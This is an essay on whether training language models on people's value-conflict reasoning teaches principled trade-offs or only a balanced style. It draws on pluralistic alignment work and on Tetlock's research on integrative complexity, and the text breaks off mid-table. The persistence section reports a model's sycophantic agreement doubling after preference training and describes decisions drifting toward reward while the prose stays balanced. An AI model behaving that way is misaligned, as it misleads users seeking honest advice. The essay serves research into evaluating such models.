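# Can training on individual value pluralism teach AI models to make principled trade-offs?

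## The question and how an answer could be tested

Individual value pluralism means that one person holds several values that can conflict. Most people care about both honesty and kindness, or both freedom and safety, and sometimes have to give up some of one for the other. Some of them think the conflict through and reach a settled compromise. Language models learn largely by imitating human writing, so a developer could train one on the reasoning of these people. It is an open empirical question whether that model would make stable, reasoned trade-offs or would only learn to sound balanced. No published study appears to have run the full experiment, so most of the evidence comes from related research on people, on the theory of choice, and on models trained for other purposes.

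### One dilemma and four replies

An 81-year-old man with early dementia lives alone in a flat and wants to stay there. He has left a gas ring burning overnight twice this year. His daughter has the legal power to move him into a care home. She wants him to live as he chooses, but she also wants him to be safe. She asks four friends what to do.

One friend tells her to move him, because nothing matters more than keeping him alive. Another says that independence and safety both matter a great deal, that every family sees these things differently, and that there is no easy answer. A third suggests he spend half of each week in the home and half in the flat. The last friend says he should stay, with the gas shut off. He may risk his own life as long as he understands the risks, but he may not risk the lives of the people upstairs. If he stops understanding the risks, she should move him. He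 will lose the cooking he loves, and she will have to accept that he might fall one night with nobody there.

The friend who would move him at once considers only one value, so that answer involves no trade-off. The friend who finds no easy answer recognizes both values but never states how one bears on the other. Psychologists who score texts for "integrative complexity" call recognizing both values differentiation and relating them integration. The half-week plan gives the daughter something to do, but the choice of half depends on which options she was comparing. If she had been choosing between the flat and sheltered housing, the midpoint would have been different even though her father's condition was the same.

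The advice to shut off the gas may be a *principled trade-off*, which is a decision between conflicting values that follows from stated reasons, stays the same when irrelevant details change, and changes when relevant ones do. *Surface hedging* means mentioning both sides without a stable rule for deciding between them. We can't tell from this one answer whether the advice is principled, because the last two conditions concern cases the daughter hasn't asked about, and a friend who phrases things thoughtfully but has no rule could have given the same advice once.

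The last friend also says what is lost by the decision. Elinor Mason's *Value Pluralism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) explains why this loss matters to philosophers. Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argued that a person can rationally regret the rejected option even after choosing correctly, because the better option is a different sort of thing and does not make up for the lesser one. Thomas Hurka replied that someone who believes in a single ultimate value can feel regret too, for example because one person got no pleasure when more pleasure went to another. We don't need to settle that dispute here, because a person who has to choose between several values has the daughter's problem whether or not those values ultimately reduce to one. Admitting the loss also has a practical use for a tester, because it shows which value was sacrificed and so makes the rule easier to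 check.

Many pluralists think a good decision doesn't need a stated rule. Mason quotes Thomas Nagel's view that practical wisdom shows itself in individual decisions over time and not in general principles, but she objects that this makes practical wisdom look like a kind of magical vision. A rule also doesn't have to be an exchange rate between values. Ruth Chang separates incommensurable values, which lack a common unit, from incomparable ones, which can't be compared at all. The gas advice needs no common unit of freedom and safety because it sets a condition on when one gives way to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses "plumping" for choosing with no reason to favour either side, and nobody should accept that as a trade-off. Someone who plumps and then writes a well-written justification is hard to tell from someone with practical wisdom until there are many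 decisions to compare.

### Conflict inside one person

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) use the term "internal pluralism" for judging by several priorities, each with its own authority. In their example, a runaway trolley will kill either a person's mother or 1,000 strangers. The wish to protect family and the wish to save the most lives are both strong, and they favor opposite choices. A person might decline to make this choice because too much is at stake on both sides, but decline to choose between running over an old sandwich and running over a plastic bag because nothing is at stake.

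Disagreement between people poses a different problem. According to Flanigan and Si, the difficulty across individuals is finding an outside rule that makes fair trade-offs, while the difficulty within one individual is learning how that person wants to reconcile the priorities. Confusing the two can spoil a training set. If half of a group would always move the father and half would always let him stay, their pooled answers would look balanced even though nobody in the group had made a trade-off.

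Most work on pluralism in AI has concerned disagreement between people. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, gave the field its vocabulary by defining three forms that pluralism in a model could take:

- An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. (The Overton window is a term from politics for the range of views that the public finds acceptable.)
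- A *steerably pluralistic* model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user or developer specifies.
- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would give it.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from this autumn, still sorts the literature by these three headings. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give Overton-style answers directly.

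Only steerable pluralism comes close to describing a single reasoner. Distributional pluralism describes a population, so a person with a settled compromise would fail it by giving the same answer every time. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* includes evidence that alignment training narrows the spread of a model's answers. For Google's Gemma 7B, the statistical distance from Americans' answers to an opinion survey rose from 0.36 before that training to 0.52 after. That is a loss if the model should stand in for a population, but it doesn't measure whether the model can weigh two values. A response can satisfy Overton pluralism and still end where the friend with no easy answer did, and Sorensen and colleagues warn of false balance if developers choose the range of reasonable answers badly. Steering could in principle target one person who values both freedom and safety, since the definition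 allows several attributes at once. But it only requires the answer to be consistent with those attributes, and doesn't specify what to do when they conflict.

The same paper does propose benchmarks that would steer a model between different trade-offs, for instance by maximising a weighted sum $w_1 o_1 + \dots + w_n o_n$ of its scores on several objectives. This is closer to what the daughter needs. But it assumes, as the paper acknowledges, that the objectives can be traded off against each other, which many pluralist philosophers deny.

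### What imitation training does

Developers train a language model in stages. The Olmo 3 models are a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI has published the data and intermediate versions from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, *pretraining*, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each passage, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

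*Midtraining* repeats the exercise on a smaller, more carefully selected set of documents (100 billion tokens in Olmo's case) before the model learns to act as an assistant. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out. Here, the documents could be essays on why someone who values both freedom and safety would let the father stay.

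In *supervised fine-tuning* the developer supplies questions with example responses, and the program makes those responses more probable. Here the examples would be the pluralists' own answers to dilemmas. In *preference training* a judge compares two responses, marking the advice about the gas, for example, as better than the remark that there is no easy answer. The program then makes the first more probable relative to the second. In *reinforcement learning* the model writes its own responses, which are scored, and the program makes high-scoring ones more likely. A fixed rule can score mathematics by checking the answer, but no such rule can check whether the father should stay at home, so a person or another model has to judge. Training then favours whatever that judge likes, including a pleasantly balanced tone.

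Here, imitating a reasoner means giving high probability to the words the reasoner would write. The model learns about the reasoning only through those words, which many different processes could produce. For example, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, fine-tuned models on chats expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from liking cheap things, liking American things, or just having opinions about cheese. The chats alone do not show which of these the model should learn.

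### Two hypotheses

Training on pluralists leaves a similar gap. The *weighing hypothesis* is that the model learns something that works like the pluralist's rule, so the facts of the case determine its decision and the model's prose reflects that decision. The *style hypothesis* is that the model learns to write like a pluralist, acknowledging both sides and ending with regret, while its decision depends on something else, such as the order of the options or what the user seems to want to hear.

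There are decent arguments both that the model would learn only the style and that it would learn the rule. The style appears in every training example and runs through the whole response, whereas the decision may take up a dozen words out of three hundred, so most of the training signal concerns style. But those dozen words are the hardest to predict without the rule, and a model that has learned only the style will keep getting them wrong. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the examples. If every dilemma about an ageing parent ends with the parent staying at home, the model can predict the ending from the topic and needs no rule. This shortcut fails if the endings vary with the facts. The model might also learn something like real weighing for family care and only the style for everything else, and this mixed result may be more likely than either pure case.

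Reading a model's answers one at a time will not show whether its trade-offs are principled. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that helps to choose a military target. It judges hitting target A morally worse than hitting B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. It gives a morally appropriate justification each time, but the three judgments form a circle, so no ranking of the values at stake could have produced them. Wasson and colleagues call producing acceptable answers "moral performance" and reserve "moral competence" for producing them in response to the considerations that matter.

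### Five observations that would tell them apart

The two hypotheses make different predictions about a model trained on people like the friend who would shut off the gas.

| Observation | If the model learned to weigh | If the model learned a style |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency across rewordings | The decision is the same whether the question mentions freedom or safety first | The decision moves with order and phrasing |
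| Response to relevant changes | The father moves once he no longer understands the danger | The decision ignores the change or moves erratically |
| Match between reasons and choice | A reader can predict the decision from the stated rule | The rule points one way and the decision goes another |
| Transfer to new kinds of dilemma | The rule also decides whether a patient may refuse surgery | The balanced tone carries over and the rule does not |
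| Persistence under optimization pressure | The rule holds through later training and hostile prompting | The tone stays while decisions drift towards whatever earns reward |

One test is whether a model makes the same choice when the situation is reworded. The tester has to keep the model from hedging, so Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, gave models a simulated job, two defensible options and little time, and recorded whether they took a specific action. They wrote five paraphrases of each situation and ran each version 100 times, because a single answer cannot reveal a tendency. For one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, paraphrasing alone changed the rate of taking the action by as much as 99 percentage points. Such results are evidence against weighing, though Libert and colleagues note that the model may either have a policy that surface wording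 obscures or have no policy at all. People also reverse their choices when the order of options changes, so the fair standard is the consistency of the people the model imitates. Consistency alone does not show that a model is weighing values, since a model that always moves the father would also pass this test.

*Relevant changes.* The remedy is to vary something that ought to matter. Libert and colleagues raised the stakes in five steps and compared the net change in the model's decision rate with its total movement. Suppose the model lets the father stay at rates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 as the danger grows. Net change and total movement are both 0.8, so the ratio is 1. If the rates are 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1, the net change is still 0.8 but the total movement is 1.8, so the ratio falls to 0.44. The measure they used corrects for sampling noise, which this example leaves out. Libert and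 colleagues also added facts that removed the conflict. In one such case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was acting for a financial service. The legal team had reported errors in the internal documents, and a customer had asked to read the data policy online. The model still insisted on giving the customer details of the policy, so its preference was firm but no longer responded to the situation.

When a model imitates a person, that person decides which changes to a dilemma are relevant. One answer per dilemma from each pluralist is therefore too few. The experiment's designer needs the same person's answers to several variants of each dilemma, with some of those answers held back from training.

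Naming the relevant considerations is easier than deciding between them. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that frontier models' own marking schemes for moral cases captured 83 to 89% of the considerations in schemes written by people. This is good evidence against the claim that models overlook what matters, but the friend with no easy answer could also name the considerations. In a stricter test, the model states its rule in one conversation and makes decisions in others, and a reader who knows only the rule tries to predict the decisions. The conversations are separate so that the model can't fit its reasons to a choice it has already made. Checking the decisions alone isn't enough, because *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that models with similar output accuracy had very different scores for following the intended decision process.

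*Transfer.* The friend's rule lets people run risks they understand and that fall on themselves. Under this rule, a competent adult may refuse an operation, but a parent may not use the same reason to refuse one for a small child. A model trained only on cases about elderly parents should get both of these cases right if it learned the rule. Failure would be weaker evidence than success, because the people the model imitates may themselves apply one rule to their families and another to hospitals.

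*Persistence.* Optimization pressure is anything that pushes a model towards a higher score or another goal after its values were trained, such as reinforcement learning, further fine-tuning or adversarial prompting. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after preference training and stayed elevated through reinforcement learning. A model changed in this way might side with a daughter who hints that she would rather move her father, while still writing well about his independence. Of the five observations, this one matters most for a model in use, but it is probably the weakest at separating the hypotheses, because further training can erase a real rule or leave a mere style intact. The most informative result would be a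 model whose decisions change while its prose stays as balanced as before.

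## Interviews, archives and experiments on people whose values conflict

A developer who wants to train a model on people's considered compromises first has to find people who make them, and then recognise the reasoning in what they write. Psychologists have worked on a version of this problem since the 1960s. They have a scale for how far a text connects competing considerations, and a theory of when people make the effort to connect them. Much of the evidence comes from Philip Tetlock's research group at the University of California, Berkeley.

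### Scoring a text

The scale for integrative complexity runs from 1 to 7. Tetlock, Peterson and Berry (1993), in *Flattering and Unflattering Personality Portraits of Integratively Simple and Complex Managers*, trace it to a test that asked people to complete openings such as "When I am in doubt" and add at least one more sentence to each. Researchers have since scored speeches, private letters, diplomatic messages and court opinions the same way.

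A scorer looks for differentiation and then for integration, which can't occur without it. Suppose the daughter whose father keeps leaving the gas on wrote down her thoughts. These invented passages would earn roughly the four main scores:

- Score 1: "He has to go into a home. He has left the gas on twice, and next time he could kill himself. I don't see what there is to discuss."
- Score 3: "He loves that flat and it would break his heart to leave. But I also lie awake wondering whether the gas is on."
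- Score 5: "He loves that flat and he isn't safe in it. Which of those should decide depends on whether he still understands the danger. While he does, he can stay. When he doesn't, he moves."
- Score 7: "His wish to stay counts for more while he understands the danger. But he gets confused in strange places, so moving him early could cost him the very judgment that makes it safe to leave him alone. The neighbours are a separate matter, because shutting off the gas protects them however bad his memory gets. If a carer can come every day, I'd wait. If the carer leaves, I might decide the other way within a week, and people would think I'd changed my mind."

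At 5, a single condition links the two considerations. At 7, the considerations also affect each other, and the writer tracks several conditions at once.

Scores of 2, 4 and 6 are for texts in between. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) lists qualifiers and admissions of uncertainty among the features that can earn an in-between score. So a writer can get from 1 to 2 by hedging, and can reach 3 by naming both sides. The friend who told the daughter there was no easy answer would probably get about a 3. Only scores above 3 require a text to contain anything that could serve as a rule.

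Trained scorers agree well with each other, with correlations between .84 and .89 in Tetlock's studies from the 1980s. But a high score doesn't establish that the writer has made a principled trade-off. Tetlock's 1984 paper *Cognitive Style and Political Belief Systems in the British House of Commons* illustrates a score of 7 with a politician's remarks about the budget. The politician says that no simple rule settles the tension between welfare spending and private-sector growth. Priorities depend a lot on the pound, the trade balance and unemployment, so they change from year to year and the government looks inconsistent. This is a principled trade-off with a complicated rule if the same economic conditions would always produce the same priorities. Otherwise it is a sophisticated excuse for having no rule, and the passage doesn't show which it is. Tetlock's example of a 5 explains why the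 Opposition attacked a steel bill in public while helping to improve it in committee, which involves no trade-off by the speaker.

Scores on the scale also don't depend on which position the writer takes. Tetlock points out that Karl Marx and Adam Smith made highly complex arguments for opposite economic systems.

### When people take the trouble

Tetlock proposed the *value pluralism model* to explain why some people reason more complexly than others. It assumes that people prefer the least effortful way to resolve an inconsistency. If the daughter cares far more about safety than about independence, she can easily play down the weaker value by telling herself that her father would hardly notice the move, or build up the stronger one by dwelling on the fire risk. Neither works well if both values matter a great deal to her, and to a similar degree. She then has to work out how each option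 affects each value separately, and perhaps find a rule for deciding between them.

The model therefore requires both values to be important, and about equally so. Two equally trivial values would give a person nothing worth thinking about. Tetlock first applied this to whole ideologies, and in 1986 he stated it for individual people and particular issues.

Koo and Min (2001), in *Integrative Complexity of Reasoning*, tested the individual version in Korea. They had people rank basic social and political values and reason about policy issues that set pairs of those values against each other. Three quantities predicted how complexly a person reasoned about an issue: how close together the person ranked the two values, how highly the person ranked them on average, and the interaction between these two measures. Whether the person was liberal or conservative added little to the prediction beyond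 these three.

So the same person can reason complexly about one issue and simply about another. Tetlock suggests that a conservative may have to think hard about compulsory military service, which sets individual freedom against national security, while a social democrat may have to think hard about redistribution, which can set equality against economic growth. These psychologists don't discuss training sets, but one inference is that a developer building one would be mistaken to recruit "pluralists" and collect their views on everything. The developer would need to know which issues bring each person's values into conflict.

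Not every study supports the model. Among 126 university students of social science, business and technology, conflict between values did not have the effect the model predicts. Students with more complex reasoning did, however, put more weight on values that concern other people's welfare, and less on personal success and power.

Tetlock also came to think that the original model left out too much of the social setting. Tetlock, Peterson and Lerner (1996), in *Revising the value pluralism model of ideological reasoning*, added assumptions about which values conflict and who is watching. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, describe what follows for people in authority. Some trade-offs, such as lives against money, offend observers so much that merely discussing them is damaging. An official may care deeply about both sides, have to choose, and still have every reason to keep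 the reasoning quiet. The revised model lists several ways of doing this:

- The official can conceal the decision, for example by leaving it to a committee that few people have heard of.
- Vague appeals to shared values can obscure what is being given up. Fiske and Tetlock's example is a central bank that talks about long-term prosperity when it is accepting fewer jobs now for lower inflation later.
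- The official can delay the decision or pass it to somebody else.
- Politicians in opposition, who don't have to make the choice, can attack those who do for having made it.

Fiske and Tetlock conclude that honest, complex reasoning that makes a trade-off explicit is likely to be the least politically effective strategy. Officials who avoid it do the reverse of surface hedging, because they weigh one thing against another but publish a statement that doesn't show how. Official documents may therefore be a poor source for learning how people who make hard trade-offs for a living reason.

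### Politicians in private and in public

Tetlock first compared the complexity of politicians' thinking using speeches by United States senators. Those with extremely conservative voting records made less complex policy statements than moderates and liberals. But senators give speeches to influence people, so the speeches may not reflect how they think. The Senate also had almost no socialists, so Tetlock couldn't check whether complexity falls on the far left too, as his model predicts.

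Tetlock dealt with both problems by using older interviews. In 1967 the political scientist Robert Putnam and two assistants had interviewed 93 of a random sample of 110 members of the British House of Commons. The interviews lasted 75 minutes on average, and the interviewers promised complete confidentiality. Some MPs criticised their own party and even themselves. Tetlock took ten paragraph-length statements from each of 89 transcripts and gave them to three scorers who didn't know who had spoken or what he was testing.

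| Group | Number of members | Mean complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme socialists | 12 | 2.17 |
| Moderate socialists | 41 | 3.07 |
| Moderate conservatives | 24 | 2.65 |
| Extreme conservatives | 12 | 1.97 |

The extreme socialists scored too low for rigid thinking to be simply a feature of right-wing politics, and the two moderate groups' scores differed too much for it to be simply a feature of extremism. The value pluralism model can explain why scores peaked left of centre. According to the psychologist Milton Rokeach, whose theory Tetlock used, moderate socialists value freedom and equality about equally, while conservatives put freedom first and extreme socialists put equality first.

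This is decent evidence, but Tetlock inferred these politicians' values from their party membership and views on state control of the economy rather than measuring them. Labour was also in government at the time, and politicians who have to defend unpopular decisions tend to speak in more complex terms than politicians in opposition. Tetlock replies that being in government can't fully explain the result, because moderate Conservatives in opposition scored higher than extreme socialists on the governing side. That seems right, though a speaker's position clearly matters in some settings. On the US Supreme Court, members of majority factions wrote more complex opinions than members of minorities or of unanimous courts, regardless of ideological content.

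The interviews can't establish what causes what, either. Holding two strong values may push people into complex reasoning. People who dislike ambiguity may also be drawn to ideologies with one supreme value, and Tetlock thinks both could be true. This matters to a developer who hopes that giving a model two equally important values will make it reason well about them, because if the style of thinking comes first, the values alone won't produce it.

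Even the moderate socialists averaged only about 3, the score for recognising several considerations without connecting them. Some of their individual statements must have scored higher. Still, they were the most pluralistic group according to the theory, and much of what they said in long private conversations about their own profession was at or below the level of the friend with no easy answer. If a developer collected ordinary talk from such people, a large part of it would show differentiation without integration.

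The American debate about slavery shows why nobody should treat complex reasoning as a sign of moral quality. Tetlock, Armor and Peterson (1994) applied the same scoring to political positions from before the Civil War. As Tetlock and colleagues summarise it, simple reasoners were over-represented among both the extreme opponents and the extreme supporters of slavery, and complex reasoners in the centre, among the Free-Soil Republicans and the Democrats around James Buchanan. These centrists looked for compromises that would preserve the Union, avoid war and permit slavery in many states.

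The value pluralism model accounts for this well. Someone who cares about the Union and civil peace as well as freedom has to think through a conflict that doesn't arise for an abolitionist who puts the freedom of enslaved people above everything else. But the abolitionists were right about slavery, and the centrists' more elaborate reasoning gave too little weight to enslaved people. An intricate and stable rule for combining considerations can still give them the wrong weights. A developer who filtered the speeches of the 1850s for high complexity would keep many arguments for tolerating slavery and discard many for ending it.

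### Who is listening

Besides values, the audience affects how complexly people reason. Tetlock found this in experiments on *accountability*, the expectation of having to justify one's views to somebody. In one of his 1983 studies, which Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarises, people who expected to face somebody they knew to be liberal or conservative moved their stated positions towards that person's, and their thinking became no more complex. People who didn't know the other person's views kept their positions and thought in more complex ways. Tetlock calls this "preemptive self-criticism", because they seemed to be anticipating objections.

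*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports a larger experiment, in which 325 participants gave their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some participants expected no discussion. Others expected a taped discussion in which they would explain and justify their opinions to another participant. The experimenters described this partner as consistently liberal or consistently conservative, or said nothing about the partner's views. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their opinions on a scale, and half did so afterwards.

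| Expected partner | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, opinion first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Opinions are scored from 1 to 7, with higher numbers more liberal. Among people who wrote their thoughts first, a partner with unknown views raised complexity by about half a point. A liberal or conservative partner shifted opinions toward the partner's side. Among people who had already committed to an opinion, every kind of accountability lowered complexity, and they wrote more thoughts supporting the view they had just recorded. Commitment without accountability did not have this effect.

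People shifted reliably towards the partner's views only when they had written out their own thoughts first. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the shift to be more or less automatic, whether or not people had time to think. Those who wrote out their thoughts seem to have reasoned their way towards the partner, perhaps by imagining how that person saw the issue. So time to think doesn't protect people from drifting towards an audience's views, and the thinking may even produce the drift.

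The main effect was also small, which limits what we can conclude from it. The average score rose from 1.56 to 2.05, so the average text went from nearly one-sided to slightly closer to recognising a second side. No text in the experiment scored 7. An unknown audience made people notice more objections, but there's little sign that it made many of them work out how to settle a conflict.

Tetlock and his co-workers studied only people, so applying these results to language models is an inference. The obvious comparison is with preference training. A judge with consistent tastes resembles the partner with known views, because a model can learn those tastes from thousands of comparisons. If the comparison holds, we should expect training to move a model's positions towards the raters' positions, but not expect it to make the model's reasoning more complex. But a person chooses how to respond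 to an audience, while training makes rewarded outputs more likely, so the mechanisms could differ a lot even where the results look alike.

The lesson for collecting human examples is better supported, since it concerns human writers. Interviewers commonly ask for an answer first and then for the reasons. In the 1989 experiment, this order produced the simplest and most one-sided reasoning whenever people expected to defend themselves. Developers would probably do better to ask for the reasoning first and to keep the writers from learning what they hope to hear. Psych Safety's summary mentions a similar proposal for governments by the political scientist Alexander George, who wanted advisers to debate policy without knowing what the leadership thought.

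Laboratory results like these may not carry over to offices. In *Do the Right Thing*, professionals from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability didn't always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information. It could also push them towards information acceptable to the people they felt they answered to. Most people at work know their audience well, so the condition that favours complex reasoning may be unusual outside a laboratory. However, Koo and Min found that people assigned a highly accountable role reasoned more complexly, and that more complex reasoning was associated with negotiated agreements that better combined the two sides' interests.

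### Evading the decision

Some people answer to several audiences that disagree, so moving towards one means moving away from another. In a 2000 experiment by Green, Visser and Tetlock, people coped with such cross-pressures either by using low-effort tactics to evade the choice or by working hard to find a complex compromise.

A 1994 experiment by Tetlock and Boettger casts doubt on the idea that simple thinkers evade trade-offs and complex thinkers compromise. As Fiske and Tetlock describe it, participants played officials at the US Food and Drug Administration and judged a fictional anticlotting drug called Carozile. The drug would save 300, 600 or 900 people, and its side effects would kill 0, 100 or 300. Some participants decided whether to let the drug onto the market, and others whether to let it stay there. Some were anonymous and others publicly accountable.

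Publicly accountable participants became much keener to put off the decision when the drug was banned and would kill some people while saving more. Many wanted to wait a year, the longest delay on offer, although the experimenters had told them there was almost no chance of finding a safer drug in that time. They also readily referred the decision to an invented "Agency for Cost Benefit Analysis" when they could. Complex thinkers were especially uncomfortable with both options. They could see that people would die whether or not the drug was approved, and they wanted somebody else to choose.

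So the ability to see both sides doesn't distinguish people who build a compromise from those who evade the decision. The situation seems to matter more. Participants evaded most when they would have to answer publicly for deaths caused by changing the status quo, and when the experiment let them avoid deciding. A compromise also has to be possible. The daughter can shut off the gas and let her father stay, but an official can't approve a drug for the people it will save and ban it for the people it will kill when nobody can tell the two groups apart in advance.

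People can easily evade a dilemma by writing a respectable sentence such as "this is a matter for the family and their doctor." A set of human answers will include such evasions alongside real compromises, and the evasions may score just as well for complexity. A tester has to prevent them in people too, as Libert and colleagues did in language models.

### Thought or presentation

These findings don't settle whether the scale measures how people think or only how they express themselves. People who expect to be challenged may just write more carefully, and politicians with responsibilities may have learned to sound judicious. There is a similar question about whether a model trained on pluralists has learned a rule or a style. Psychologists have had several decades to look for ways to settle the question about the scale.

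One approach is to remove the audience. Putnam's interviews were confidential, and the differences between groups of politicians still appeared. In the 1989 experiment, Tetlock and colleagues told participants that nobody could trace their written thoughts to them, that researchers at another institution would analyse those thoughts, and that only the opinion scales would go to the discussion partner. The increase in complexity therefore appeared in notes that participants believed were private. But they were also preparing for a conversation, so they may have been using the notes to rehearse how they would present themselves.

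In the same experiment, when Tetlock and colleagues controlled statistically for the number of liberal and conservative thoughts in the private notes, the public shift towards the partner's views got smaller but didn't disappear. This suggests that part of the shift went along with a change in what people were thinking, and part was probably for show. Socially anxious participants wrote more complex thoughts for a partner with unknown views, and less complex ones when they had already committed themselves and expected a conservative partner, so their motive may well have been social even if the thinking was real.

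A better test is how people use the evidence. Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 students to predict another student's grades and to estimate how likely it was that a psychotherapy patient was a child abuser. Half expected an interview about how they had formed their impressions. If accountability only made people cautious, the students expecting an interview should have stayed near the middle of the scale whatever they read.

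When the description contained only a few useful facts, accountable participants, who expected an interview, made predictions about as extreme as everyone else's. When it contained several facts pointing the same way, their predictions were more extreme. On the child-abuse question, they moved 3.65 points from the midpoint of an 11-point scale, compared with 2.65 for people who expected no interview. They also wrote more complex descriptions in the conditions with extra information. Accountable participants were using more of the evidence in their judgments, which is hard to reconcile with fence-sitting.

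However, controlling for the complexity of people's writing weakened the relationship between accountability and their predictions without removing it entirely. Either the complexity scale misses some of the relevant thinking, or accountability also works in some other way. I think the most defensible reading is that, in this experiment, more complex writing accompanied a real change in how people used information. It would be too strong to say that complex writing is the same as complex thinking.

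### What complexity costs

The people in that experiment also used the irrelevant information. Tetlock and Boettger had designed it around the *dilution effect*, in which irrelevant facts weaken a prediction that people would otherwise make with confidence. Participants predicting the grades of a student called Robert learned that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some also learned that he was cheerful, that friends thought him honest, that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, or that he had never dated anyone for more than two months. Other students had already judged such facts worthless for predicting grades.

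Participants who expected no interview predicted a grade average about 0.58 points away from the middle value of 3.0 when they had no irrelevant facts about Robert, and 0.32 points away when they did. For accountable participants, the distance fell from 0.62 to 0.11, so a description of Robert's hobbies and temperament almost eliminated the effect of a tenfold difference in studying. What they wrote shows why. One participant took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades, and another decided that cheerful people are superficial. Among people who had read the irrelevant facts, those who wrote more complexly made less extreme predictions.

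Accountable people in this experiment got better at responding to relevant details but worse at ignoring irrelevant ones, and a principled trade-off requires both skills. They used more of what they read without getting better at judging what was relevant. The task was prediction, so the result may not fully apply to choices between values. But a daughter determined to consider everything might well let the colour of a care home's curtains influence her decision, even if she writes impressively about her reasons. Tests of a model should therefore include irrelevant details that seem relevant, because a model that imitates complex writers could learn to use them.

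The drug experiment shows that delay can do harm. If the drug saves 900 people and kills 100, waiting a year for an alternative that almost certainly won't arrive is a bad decision, however well the official understands the dilemma. A complex reasoner can also lose out to an unreasonable opponent. Giving weight to every objection encourages the other side to raise more, and a negotiator who always looks for a middle position can be moved by a more extreme opening demand. Koo and Min's more complex negotiators reached better agreements, but an opponent who doesn't want an agreement can use the negotiations to stall.

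People who reason in more complex ways also differ in other ways that a developer might not want to copy. Tetlock and colleagues studied 131 MBA students at Berkeley and scored complexity from stories the students wrote about pictures. Trained observers who didn't know the scores spent a weekend with 94 of the students. On questionnaires, the complex students scored higher on openness and creativity but lower on conscientiousness and social compliance. Observers who assessed management skills rated them higher on initiative and on seeing themselves objectively, while observers who assessed personality found them narcissistic and somewhat antagonistic. The complex students' stories also showed a stronger interest in power.

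These are average differences in an unusual group, so we can't infer anything about a single writer from them. But they suggest that a developer who recruits people for their complexity will also be selecting for other traits. It is unclear whether a model would pick up those traits from essays about ageing parents, but the developer could check fairly easily by having readers rate the essays for arrogance as well as balance.

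Selecting people may be the wrong approach anyway. *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010), a review of more than thirty years of research, treats integrative complexity as a person's state at a particular time and reserves the term "conceptual complexity" for the stable trait. The accountability experiments fit that distinction, since people randomly assigned to different audiences wrote differently. The British politicians were moderately consistent across the ten statements Tetlock took from each, with a reliability of .67, but all ten came from one interview. A developer would have to score the texts themselves rather than assume that someone who wrote one thoughtful essay will write another.

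### Courses that teach it

If complexity is partly a state, teaching might increase it. *Being Muslim Being British*, a course for young British Muslims, tried to do this by having participants explore the different values at stake in questions that extremists present as simple. In its evaluation, the reasoning of 81 participants scored higher for complexity after the course than before. The course is probably the closest human counterpart to training a model on value pluralism, though that comparison is again an inference.

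The increase is encouraging, but a comparison of the same people before and after the course can't show that it taught them to weigh values. They may have got used to the task, become more relaxed about talking to the people running the course, or changed for reasons unrelated to it. They may also have learned what the teachers want to hear, which they didn't know at the start. By the end they have spent many hours with people who plainly approve of seeing several sides, and a participant who wants to please them can do so by writing that way. In the accountability experiments, people adapted their opinions to a known audience, so they could presumably adapt their style to one as well.

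A school course with 199 pupils raises the same question with a larger group. More pupils make the average more precise, but they don't show whether a pupil who writes a more complex answer would also decide differently. To find out, a researcher would randomly assign classes to this course or an equally engaging one on another subject. Months later, someone unconnected with either course would give all the pupils new dilemmas, each in several versions, with some changes that ought to affect the decision and some that ought not to. The pupils would have to choose, and "it depends" would count as an answer only if they said what it depended on.

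## Experiments on sacred values and taboo trade-offs

A course can teach people to look for the other side of a question, but on some questions most people think even looking for it is wrong. Suppose the manager of the care home offered the daughter £20,000 if her father moved in. The money would be useful, but she probably wouldn't count it as a reason to move him, and she might start looking for a different home. Her duty to her father would then be a *sacred value*, one she refuses to trade for money or other ordinary goods.

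Paying someone to clean the house is a *routine trade-off* because money and housework are both ordinary goods. A hospital director who can pay for either a child's liver transplant or new equipment faces a *taboo trade-off* between a sacred value and an ordinary one, and people condemn him for even considering it. If he has one liver and two dying children, he faces a *tragic trade-off* between two sacred values. Someone who would think for days about which child to save may feel that choosing between a transplant and equipment needs no thought.

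### Why a price can be an insult

Fiske and Tetlock explain the taboo by distinguishing four ways of organising a relationship. Each makes some comparisons meaningful and others senseless, so the same dinner calls for different responses:

| Relationship | Comparisons that make sense | What the guest owes for dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Communal Sharing | Who belongs and who doesn't | A hug for their mother |
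| Authority Ranking | Who ranks above whom | Perhaps loyalty or respect, if the host is the president |
| Equality Matching | Who is how many turns behind | A return invitation to a colleague |
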